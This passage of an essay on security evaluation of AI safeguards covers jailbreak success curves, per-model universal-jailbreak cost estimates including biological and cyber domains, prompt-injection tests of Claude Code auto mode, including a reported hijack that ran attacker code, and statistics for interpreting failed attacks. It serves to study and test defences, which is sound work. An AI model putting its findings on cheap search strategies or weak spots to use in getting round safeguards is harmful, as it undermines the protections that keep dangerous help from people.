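| Cisco, fixed rules | 44.7% (13.1%) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cisco, with language model | 96.2% (38.8%) | 70.4% | 75.6% | 98.0% | 28.0% |
| Skill Vetter, on OpenClaw | 98.7% (3.9%) | 2.8% | 22.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SkillSentry | 94.7% (2.3%) | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |

Skill Vetter has the highest detection rate of the four on ordinary skills, with few false alarms, but it misses nearly everything in three of the four disguised sets. Cisco's scanner detects more disguised skills when it uses a language model, but it also flags more than a third of the harmless skills in the ordinary set. The sets contain different skills, so the table shows how well the scanners detect disguised skills in general, not how a disguise changes the detection of a given skill. Results also vary between implementations. The last column imitates an older disguise that made skills easier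 for Cisco's scanner to catch in tests by Ji and colleagues, but here the version with fixed rules caught none.

SkillSentry and SkillDetonate, a scanner that Ji and colleagues built, seem to resist disguises that only change how a skill's files look, because both run the skill in a closed environment and watch what it does. SkillDetonate flagged between 83.8% and 90.5% of the real malicious skills, disguised or not, and 2% of harmless ones. Both studies aimed their disguises at scanners that read files. Li and colleagues and Ji and colleagues don't report an attack tuned against their own scanners, so these are still static tests of SkillSentry and SkillDetonate. None of these rates carry over to scanners of model files or ordinary code packages, which look for other signs.

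Some attacks get past a scanner without any adaptation because the scanner never reads the part of the package that contains them. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) put malicious instructions into the images that accompany a skill. Five public scanners, at their default settings, flagged at most four of the 36 altered packages (11.1%). Most of these warnings concerned content already in the harmless originals. Lowering the threshold would not help a scanner that examines only text and code.

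## Attack success as a function of effort

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots the model's capabilities against the amount of thinking it does, because a curve gives "a fuller picture" than one score. But it gives single rates for the monitor that screens dangerous requests, which flagged 94.8% of the biology cases in a test set and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. OpenAI reports that its later model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. These rates don't show how much more effort it would take for the failed attacks to succeed.

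A success curve S(k) gives the share of an attacker's goals achieved within a budget k. It never falls as k grows, but the curves of two systems can cross. Suppose attackers reach 5% of their goals on the first try against filter A and 8% within 1,000 tries, while against filter B they reach 1% on the first try and 60% within 1,000. B looks safer in a test with one try per goal, but an operator who expects scripted attacks with many tries should choose A.

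Evaluators can measure an attacker's budget in attempts, queries, dollars or skilled hours. Attempts are easy to count, but one attempt may be a single prompt or a long conversation. Queries include everything the attacker sends to the target, so counting them also indicates what an operator could notice. Dollars put cheap and expensive models on one scale, and hours account for skilled work that a computing bill leaves out. Attackers can substitute one resource for another, since an expert may find in an afternoon what a script finds after 100,000 queries. A report that plots success against one unit should therefore also give the amounts the attacker used of the others.

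### Estimating the curve from a test

For independent attempts, one batch of results is enough to draw the whole curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* gives the formula. If M recorded attempts at a goal include s successes, the chance that N of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(M − s, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With two successes in 100 attempts, a budget of ten attempts succeeds 19% of the time. The average of this chance over all goals is S(N). In random order, the first success comes on average at position (M + 1)/(s + 1), here about the 34th attempt.

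This formula assumes that the order of attempts doesn't matter, so it doesn't suit an attacker who learns from earlier attempts. For such an attacker, the tester has to repeat the whole search several times and record when each run first succeeds.

Errors by the judge also grow with the budget. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, 100 failed attempts will produce at least one false success for 63% of goals. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test in which the attacker asked each harmful question several times without changing it. The success rate was 100% when the judge looked only for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model graded the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review. The paper does not establish whether the extra successes are harmful answers that the model usually suppresses or incoherent ones that fool the judge. It recommends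 that testers publish records of individual attempts and failure rates at several budgets.

### Repeated sampling and its power law

The best-known success curves come from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* by Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024). Their attacker repeatedly sends the same harmful request with small random changes to its form, without using earlier answers to choose the next change. They tested 159 requests and checked by hand the answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. With altered requests, the rate was 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0% to 50% over the same range. On GPT-4o, 100 tries per request cost $9 and succeeded for half the requests.

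Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to these results:

−log(S) = a × N^(−b),

where S is the success rate within N tries. The constant a reflects how hard the model is to break at the start, and b how quickly extra tries pay off. The fitted b was similar for many models, while a varied a lot. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a curve through the two figures at 100 and 10,000 tries has a of about 3.2 and b of about 0.28. Ten times as many tries then divide −log(S) by 1.9, which gives 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000.

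The law predicted well over a short range. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the success rate at 10,000 (7,200 for images and speech). The average error was 4.6 percentage points, and the forecasts were consistently too low for models against which the attack ended with a high success rate. Forecasting the rate at 10,000 this way saves the tester nine tenths of the tries. Hughes and colleagues say that nobody has confirmed the law for much larger numbers of tries.

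Extrapolating further is risky because the formula always approaches 100% as the number of tries grows. In the earlier example, half of the goals have a 2% chance of success per try and the other half have none. A tester would measure a success rate of 9% after ten tries and 43% after 100. A power law fitted to these points forecasts 75% after 1,000 tries and 90% after 10,000, but the true rate never exceeds 50%.

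*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that the success rate does not follow a clean power law. Averages over many requests tend to look like one because requests differ in difficulty, as Schaeffer and colleagues had shown. The high-effort end of the curve depends on the hardest requests, which testers know least about. A request with a 0.1% chance of success per try will fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time, so 100 tries usually can't distinguish it from an impossible one. Feng and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that the chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Where the data show no successes, the forecast depends on that assumption.

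The size of the test set also shapes the curve. Once most requests have succeeded, the rest of the curve depends on the few hardest ones, and the remaining failures decrease exponentially. Earlier research treated this faster progress as a new law that applies at large N. *Escaping Alignment* finds it consistent with an effect of testing a limited number of requests.

A curve that flattens at the end can also be misleading. Attack success against Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off at large N. Hughes and colleagues explain that the search stopped whenever the automatic judge accepted an answer, and people later rejected some of those answers. Those requests counted as failures even though the attacker still had tries left.

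Each curve also describes only one attack. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with another known jailbreak technique, the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 6,000 to 274. No one could have predicted this improvement from the first curve, however well it fitted.

### Fifteen rounds with feedback

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, measures attack success over successive rounds instead of independent samples. In each of its 21 scenarios, a language model attacks an AI agent, sees each response and changes its approach. The agent has no memory of earlier rounds. The attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time in the first round and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time within 15 rounds.

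A static test would have scored all the agents near zero. However, the rise doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything, because 15 independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time. The first-round rates are also imprecise. Jain and colleagues collected 945 transcripts from three attackers and three defenders, or 315 per defender, so a 1% rate is about three successes.

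Their results also show that an average curve can hide large differences between models in individual scenarios. Within 15 rounds, attackers succeeded 8.3% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, rates that Jain and colleagues treat as equal. In one scenario, though, they succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4. An operator whose product resembles that scenario needs a separate curve for it. Results also depend on the choice of attacker. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though with three times as many runs.

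### Hours of skilled work

People find jailbreaks that scripts miss, so some of the best evidence on strong safeguards comes from human attackers, whose effort is measured in hours. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are language models that screen conversations with Claude for dangerous content. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, summarize a public challenge that offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a version of these classifiers. Participants spent about 3,700 hours and more than 300,000 chats on the attack. Within seven days, four of them got harmful answers to all eight target questions, and one of the four used a fully universal jailbreak.

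The average was 925 hours per successful participant and 3,700 hours per universal jailbreak. These averages are a poor guide to how long a good attacker needs, because they include the time spent by participants who failed. The time to the first success also matters more than the average if the person who finds a universal jailbreak shares it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, records how long its experts take to break each model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares two models released six months apart. The AISI team broke the first in about ten minutes, using a public attack it already knew, and needed more than seven hours for the second. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference at 40-fold. The times also vary widely by topic. For one model, the team took about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about ten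 minutes for other harmful requests. The latest models from different companies took between half an hour and five hours to break, and the team had broken every model it had tried.

More recent jailbreaks have also been developed in hours. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours to develop a universal cybersecurity jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious request in the test. OpenAI reports that AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. The testers had more access than an ordinary attacker would. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and see the classifiers' labels in real time. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks, but AISI expects further testing to turn up similar ones.

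OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with blocking switched off and 10.0% with the safeguards on. After further fixes, it solved none. That last result comes from rerunning a known attack, so it shows that the fixes worked against this attack. The search still left jailbreaks that experts could find in hours, which is a good reason not to convert one unit of effort into another.

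Davies calls hours a "pretty rough metric". They measure the time spent on one model but not the years of practice before it, and the team's methods improve along with the defences. Seven hours of work in 2026 may therefore be a stronger attack than seven hours in 2025.

Reports should also record failed attempts. Suppose three testers succeed after 2, 4 and 6 hours, and two give up after 20. The average over the successes is 4 hours, but the median over all five testers is 6, because the two who gave up would have needed more than 20. The hours spent are much more informative when reported with the number of testers, their experience and access, and how long the unsuccessful ones tried.

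### A price in dollars

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates an attacker's effort as the amount they would pay to find a universal jailbreak for the main models of four companies. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources. A program combined these at random into 1,000 candidate jailbreaks, and an experienced tester chose another 500 combinations.

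Timm and colleagues tested whether candidates could elicit help with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains. They call a candidate universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. Testing every candidate on every request would have been impractical, so they started with eight requests per domain and dropped any candidate that failed on more than half. They tested the remaining candidates on 24 new requests, applied the same threshold, and then tested those that passed on the full 72.

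Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and wants to be sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes candidates in random order, screens each on eight requests, and tests those that pass on 103. The expected cost is

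cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × duplication factor.

A standard sample-size calculation gives 103 trials as enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75%, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting the lower rate and an 80% chance of accepting the higher one. But the cost formula counts a candidate as confirmed if it succeeds in 78 of the 103 trials. A candidate whose measured rate is exactly 75% would do that more than a third of the time, even after the formula's discount for weak candidates.

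Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 100 of 1,000 candidates pass the screen, and 20 of those 100 are universal.

1. Every candidate takes 8 attempts, and the tenth that pass take 95 more, so the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts.
2. One candidate in 50 is universal, so the attacker tries about 50.
3. The search takes 50 × 17.5 = 875 attempts, which cost $43.75.
4. If the 20 universal jailbreaks are really ten pairs of near-copies, the duplication factor is 20/10 = 2, and the estimate becomes $87.50.

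Without the screen, the attacker would make 103 attempts per candidate, and the same search would cost $515.

To find near-copies, Timm and colleagues compare the techniques in each pair of successful candidates. They argue that ten variants of one idea expose a model less than ten separate ideas do. That is reasonable, but their attacker model doesn't justify doubling the estimated effort. An attacker who draws candidates at random from this pool reaches the first of the 20 successes after about 48 candidates on average, whether or not the successes resemble each other. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for luck in building the pool, since another random pool might not have included the idea that the variants share.

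These are the estimates for an attacker who screens candidates first.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

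Without screening, the prices outside biology rise to between $719 and $954 for Grok 4.5 and between $1,900 and $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues also varied the other settings, and the order of the models never changed, but the dollar amounts did. They fall when the attacker demands a more reliable jailbreak, because confirming a higher success rate takes fewer attempts. The ranking is therefore better supported than any single price, and Timm and colleagues present the prices as relative for attackers who lack their tools.

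### What "over $14,200" means

An entry of "over $14,200" means that no candidate was universal. The formula gives an infinite cost for zero successes, so Timm and colleagues used about three instead, a standard upper limit at 95% confidence when a test finds none. They conclude that an attacker will almost certainly have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists.

That wording is too strong, because the formula gives an average cost. Even if the true success rate were at the limit, an attacker drawing candidates at random would have a 63% chance of finding a jailbreak before spending the average, and roughly a 10% chance before spending a tenth of it. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the result more carefully as "no universal jailbreak found below an estimated $14,000". The limit is also the same in all twelve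 cases, although the formula uses each model's own price per attempt, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

More importantly, the price applies only to random search, which needed about 16 candidates per universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 candidates the experienced tester built from the same techniques, 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini, so an attacker with that experience would have needed only about one or two candidates. One person's experience thus cut the search by a factor of 12 for Grok and 26 for Gemini. All of the tester's candidates failed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is good evidence that these two models resist combinations of well-known techniques.

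The price of a static search is weak evidence about adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because searching against a live target for every candidate would have cost too much. They note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. Franco's tests of Claude models, described earlier, showed a similar gap. The price of a static search is therefore least informative for the most robust models, where it is highest.

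Timm and colleagues put the cost of a universal cybersecurity jailbreak for GPT-5.6 at over $14,200, while AISI's experts often developed one within hours. At $500 an hour, ten hours of expert work would cost $5,000. Both results can be correct, since AISI had much better access and was free to adapt its attacks, but a buyer who saw only the leaderboard would get a very different impression of the model than one who saw AISI's result. In February 2026, Davies and colleagues reported a universal jailbreak of an earlier system, the Constitutional Classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5. It cost $330 and took 660,000 label-only queries, but the attack had taken months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans.

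The automatic judges may also have missed some jailbreaks. Compared with human labels on 600 answers, they wrongly counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. They missed 23.6% of real successes overall and a third of those in biology. If the biology misses were spread evenly, a candidate that worked on every biology request would score only 67%, below the 75% mark. The misses can't have been entirely even, because the older Grok 4.3 had ten universal biology jailbreaks in the expert's set. But strict judging may partly explain why Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have no biology prices. The miss rate for the most robust models is unknown, because the labeled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 included no real successes.

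### Effort ratings in other fields

Other fields have long rated security by the effort an attack takes. In the United States, a burglary-resistant safe labeled TL-15 has withstood a test attack with specified tools for 15 minutes, counting only the time the tools are in use. For TL-30, the time is 30 minutes. The owner can use the rating to work out how soon a guard or an alarm response has to arrive. A detector's curve could serve the same purpose, since an operator who knows that attacks usually take 10,000 queries can plan to notice and ban the account well before then.

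Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, combines several measures of effort. Evaluators score the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product, and access to it that an attack requires. The sum of these scores is the attack potential, and a product passes at a given level if it withstands attackers up to the potential set for that level. For smart cards, evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. Prices for jailbreaks should also separate the two, because an attack can take months to develop but very little effort to repeat.

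Anthropic has proposed something similar in a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. Two of its four scores concern effort. Discoverability is highest for a public technique and lowest for one that takes months of specialist work to find or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Ease of weaponization measures how much work and skill an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack. The other two scores cover how much the jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools and how many kinds of task it works for.

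The scale rates a jailbreak that somebody has already found, so it can't replace a success curve for the whole system. The scores also add up to one level from 0 to 4, so a hard-to-find jailbreak with serious consequences can get the same rating as an easy-to-find one that does less harm. The separate scores are more useful to an operator, particularly because discoverability can change suddenly when someone publishes the technique.

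## What a failed attack shows

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code, for individual and team plans. In this mode users no longer approve each action. They rely on the injection probes described earlier and on a classifier that blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. Two other Claude models did equally well.

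Less than three weeks later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi (2026), published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. It describes an attack on the same model in the same mode that worked 60% to 80% of the time. The user asked only for a summary of a website, and the attacker's code ran on the user's computer. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* gives the counts behind these percentages. One version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and another worked in three of five runs in one configuration and four of five in a second. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reported that Anthropic had not publicly addressed the finding.

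| | Trajectory Labs | Rehberger |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 72 scenarios, ten runs each | Three variants of one attack, five runs each |
| Attacker's goal | Irreversible harm, such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing for passwords | Running the attacker's code |
| Model the attack was built for | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 5 in auto mode |
| Successes | 0 of 720 | 10 of 15 |

Both results can be correct, since the two tests used different attacks with different goals. Rehberger's result contradicts only a conclusion that people might draw from the first test. Rehberger cites a post by Boris Cherny of Anthropic, according to which layered defences could bring the success of unseen injections down to approximately zero. To get from "our attacks failed" to "the detector is secure", a tester needs five premises:

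1. The attacks were strong enough to defeat an insecure detector.
2. The sample was large enough to catch rare successes.
3. The attempts were independent, so each one added information.
4. The judge recognised the successes.
5. Future attackers will resemble the testers.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works. A test can only show that certain attacks failed. The premises connect that result to a claim of robustness, and a tester can check the first four at least in part.

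### Zero successes in 720 attempts

If every attempt independently succeeds with chance p, the retry formula gives a chance of (1 − p)^n that n attempts all fail. If p were large, 720 failures in a row would be very unlikely, so the tester looks for the largest p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

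p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three, which is also the basis for the lower limits on jailbreak prices described earlier. For 720 attempts with no successes, it gives an upper limit of 0.42% on the true success rate. If the true rate were higher, the test would have found at least one success more than 95% of the time. This limit is less reassuring than a reported 0.00%, because an attacker who succeeds on 0.42% of tries has even odds of succeeding within about 165 tries.

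The calculation treats the 720 attempts as independent, but the ten runs of each scenario share the same task and injected text, so they tend to succeed or fail together. All 720 runs can still be used to estimate how often attacks succeed in these 72 scenarios, as long as the model's randomness makes runs of the same scenario differ. The repeats add much less information about other scenarios of the same kind. In the extreme case, an attack either always works in a scenario or never does, so nine of the ten runs are redundant, n is 72, and the limit is 4.1%. If the attack always worked in that share of scenarios, about one in 25, the test would still find no successes 5% of the time.

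Most tests lie between these extremes. A common approximation for the number of independent attempts is

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ the correlation between them, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 720 runs are worth about 131 independent ones, and the limit is 2.3%. A test without successes can't be used to estimate ρ, because it contains no successes that could cluster. Elsewhere they do cluster. In the Gray Swan test of Claude Fable 5.1 described earlier, all successes came from 18 of the 40 scenarios.

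Scenarios can also be related. If the 72 scenarios were variations on 12 attack techniques, and each technique worked either in all of its scenarios or in none, n would be 12 and the limit 22%. Anthropic does not report how many distinct techniques the scenarios contain. A security report should therefore give the number of attempts, scenarios, and distinct attack techniques.

Like any confidence interval, these limits cover only further attempts from the same source. Rehberger's attack came from a different source, so its success rate contradicts neither 0.42% nor 4.1%. In an extreme example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails once in a billion random cases, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker doesn't choose cases at random and may find a failure on the first try.

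### Intervals for small counts

The rule of three works only for zero successes. For other counts, the textbook 95% interval around an observed share p̂ is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

This formula fails for the small or lopsided counts that are common in security tests. For zero successes it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, and for four successes in five runs it gives 45% to 115%. This happens because the formula estimates the uncertainty from p̂, which is unreliable for that purpose when n is small or p̂ is close to 0 or 1.

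The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every true rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, with the standard error calculated from p instead of p̂. Solving for p gives

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

| Result | Observed rate | Wilson interval (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 in auto mode, 0 of 720 attempts | 0% | 0% to 0.53% |
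| The same test counted by scenario, 0 of 72 | 0% | 0% to 5.1% |
| Rehberger, 3 of 5 runs | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| Rehberger, 4 of 5 runs | 80% | 38% to 96% |

The upper limits for zero successes are slightly higher than those from the rule of three, mainly because the Wilson interval allows for error in both directions and the rule of three in only one.

Five runs are too few to distinguish a success rate of 30% from one of 80%, but they show that this attack works far more often than 4.1% of the time, which is enough to support Rehberger's argument. The interval covers only further runs of an attack that Rehberger had already developed. It doesn't show how often a new idea for an attack on auto mode would work, or how many ideas fail for each one published.

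### Scoring each goal by the best attack on it

A tester who has tried several attacks can average over all of them, or count a goal as achieved if at least one attack achieved it. In one common definition of robustness that Carlini and colleagues give, the tester takes the most damaging permitted change to each input, and averages only over the inputs. Applied to a detector, with s(a, g) = 1 if attack a achieves goal g and 0 if it doesn't, the two scores are

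average score = mean of s(a, g) over all attacks and goals,

best-attack score = mean over all goals of the maximum of s(a, g) over all attacks.

Suppose three attacks achieve 20, 15 and 5 of 100 goals, and no two achieve the same goal. The average score is 13%, and the best single attack scores 20%. The best-attack score, which counts a goal if any of the attacks achieves it, is 40%. An attacker who can try all three would get this score. The average also depends on how many bad attacks the tester includes. Adding two attacks that never work would lower it to 8% without any change in the detector, while the best-attack score would remain 40%.

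The Auto Mode results show how much an average success rate can understate the risk from an informed attacker. Combining Rehberger's 15 runs with the 720 from Trajectory Labs would give an overall success rate of 1.4%, but an attacker who has read Rehberger's post will not pick one of the 73 scenarios at random.

Best-attack scores rise with the number of attacks, so a score from 20 attacks on one detector isn't comparable to a score from three attacks on another. The judge's false successes also accumulate, as they do with repeated attempts, so testers should check the winning attempt for each goal by hand. To measure how reliable the best attack is, they should run it again on fresh attempts, because luck accounts for part of any winner's lead.

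### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let T be the true success rate, f the share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts, and m the share of successes that it misses. The judge reports

observed rate = T × (1 − m) + (1 − T) × f,

and solving for T gives

T = (observed rate − f) / (1 − f − m).

Timm and colleagues measured a false-positive rate f of 2.3% and a miss rate m of 23.6% for their automatic judges. At those rates, an observed success rate of 50% corresponds to a true rate of about 64%, because the judges mark successes as failures much more often than they mark failures as successes.

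The correction stops working when the observed success rate is low. If no attack succeeded, the judges would still report a 2.3% success rate, so the formula returns a negative number for an observed 1%. The 95% interval for f runs from 1.1% to 4.4%, so even its lower end accounts for all the reported successes. Without further checks, a tester can't tell whether the true rate behind an observed 1% is above zero. People can remove the false positives by checking the few accepted answers by hand, but finding the misses requires reading a random sample of the answers that the judges rejected.

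A judge's misses also weaken a result of zero successes. If the judge missed 23.6% of successes, the upper limit on the success rate from 720 independent attempts would rise from 0.42% to about 0.54%, a small change compared with the effect of dependence between attempts. But a judge can also miss nearly all successes in a particular kind of answer, and then a reported zero is very weak evidence that the attacks failed.

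The miss rate of 23.6% is uncertain because it depends on the share of answers the judges accepted. Timm and colleagues drew about equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers for the two models that attacks often defeated, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these 400 answers, the judges accepted 194, of which 188 were real successes, and rejected 206, of which 58 were real successes. If the judges rejected far more than half of all answers in the full run, they missed a larger share of successes there than in the sample. For example, if they accepted only 10% of answers, and 28% of the rejected answers were real successes, as in the sample, they would have missed about 72% of all successes. The correction from 50% to 64% is fairly reliable because it assumes roughly the same mix of accepted and rejected answers as the sample.

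The second reason is that the human labels changed. In the first round, people labeled five of 100 GPT-5.5 answers as real jailbreaks, and the judges had missed all five. Reviewers who did not know the earlier verdicts then checked all 84 answers on which people and judges had disagreed, and decided that none of the five was a jailbreak. Across all models, the judges' miss rate fell from 28.5% to 23.6%. The review probably corrected real labeling mistakes. But nobody reviewed the answers on which people and judges had agreed, so the review could only increase their agreement, and any errors they shared stayed in the data.

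### When failure is evidence

A failed attack is evidence of security only if the attack would probably have succeeded against an insecure detector. Suppose that, before the test, the chance that a detector is insecure is w. The tester's attack defeats an insecure detector with chance b and never defeats a secure one. After the attack fails, the chance that the detector is insecure is

w(1 − b) / (w(1 − b) + 1 − w).

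Suppose a detector has a 50% chance of being insecure before the test (w = 50%). If the attack defeats 90% of insecure detectors (b = 90%), its failure lowers that chance to 9%. If the attack defeats only 10% of them, its failure lowers the chance only to 47%, which is little evidence of security. The evidence for b has to come from outside the failed test. For instance, Nasr and colleagues' search methods defeated most of the twelve defences they were tried on, so withstanding them would be some evidence that a defence is secure.

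Anthropic reports that, without auto mode or any other added safeguard, the Trajectory Labs attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the latest Claude models. That would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if three models faced the full set. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to stop. Even if it had no effect, a second set of 2,160 independent attempts at the same rate would have a 14% chance of producing no successes. The test is evidence that these Claude models resist these attacks, but it provides very little evidence about the classifier and the probes.

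The same attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, when the agent had full access, and 5.83% of the time when Codex automatically reviewed its actions. The test could therefore measure the benefit of OpenAI's safeguard but not of Anthropic's. Trajectory Labs had also withheld the scenarios from Anthropic, so Anthropic could not have trained its defences on them.

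Another test in Anthropic's article had a less impressive result than zero successes in 720 attempts, but it is more informative about the classifier because its attacks were designed to find weaknesses and did find some. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier at first missed 12% of them. Anthropic improved it using some of the successful attacks, and the miss rate over all the attacks fell to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

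### A defence that held against a weak attack

Progent defends AI agents by checking each tool call against rules about what the task permits, rather than by trying to recognise malicious text. A language model writes these rules and can widen them as the agent reads new material. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) tested Progent on three of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the agent. Their standard attack was a template that comes with AgentDojo. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a harmless step that somebody had already approved, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

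| Attack success rate | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the standard attack, so a capable adaptive attacker would succeed against Progent more often than 2.6% of the time. Taking the better attack in each workplace gives a mean success rate of 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite disguise made the injection less persuasive to the agent, and that this weakened the attack more than the looser rules helped it. They acknowledge that the low number may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

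Running the adaptive attack on the agent without Progent would have helped to separate these explanations, but Narisetty and colleagues did not do this. If the attack had succeeded about 26% of the time there, as the standard attack did, Progent would be responsible for the drop to 2.6%. If it had succeeded only 5% of the time, the attack would have been weak even without Progent.

The agent also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks with Progent, 27.1% compared with 45.2% under the standard attack. Some attacks may have failed simply because the agent got less done. The adaptive mean varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points, but all three runs used the same eight user tasks per workplace. The low variation shows that the experiment is repeatable, not how the result would change with other tasks or a better attack.

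Progent's developers had reported similar rates, between about 0.5% and 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks on a stronger agent model. The reduction from 25.8% to 4.2% is also good evidence that the defence works against the standard attack. The test did not include an automatically optimized attack, or one that reaches its goal using only tool calls the rules already allow. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds security tools on the same principle, name both as open threats. They describe their result as consistent with a robust defence, but do not claim to have shown that the defence is robust.

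### Checks that expose a weak attack

Several inexpensive checks can reveal that attacks failed for reasons unrelated to the detector:

- **Switch the detector off.** An attack that rarely succeeds without the detector can't show what the detector adds.
- **Follow the attack through the system.** The injected text may never have reached the model because of a formatting error or because the agent didn't open the file.
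- **Ask for the goal directly.** If the agent can't carry out the attacker's task even when its user requests it, no injection will make it do so.
- **Attack a detector with a known weakness.** The tester can use an old version or plant a flaw on purpose. An attack that misses a planted flaw would probably miss a real one.
- **Give the attacker more.** Extra attempts, access or knowledge should not reduce success, a rule that also exposes masked gradients in image classifiers.
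- **Show the judge some real successes.** A judge that rejects them will report a low success rate whatever the attacks achieve.
- **Send harmless items through.** A system that has crashed, or that blocks everything, also has an attack success rate of zero.

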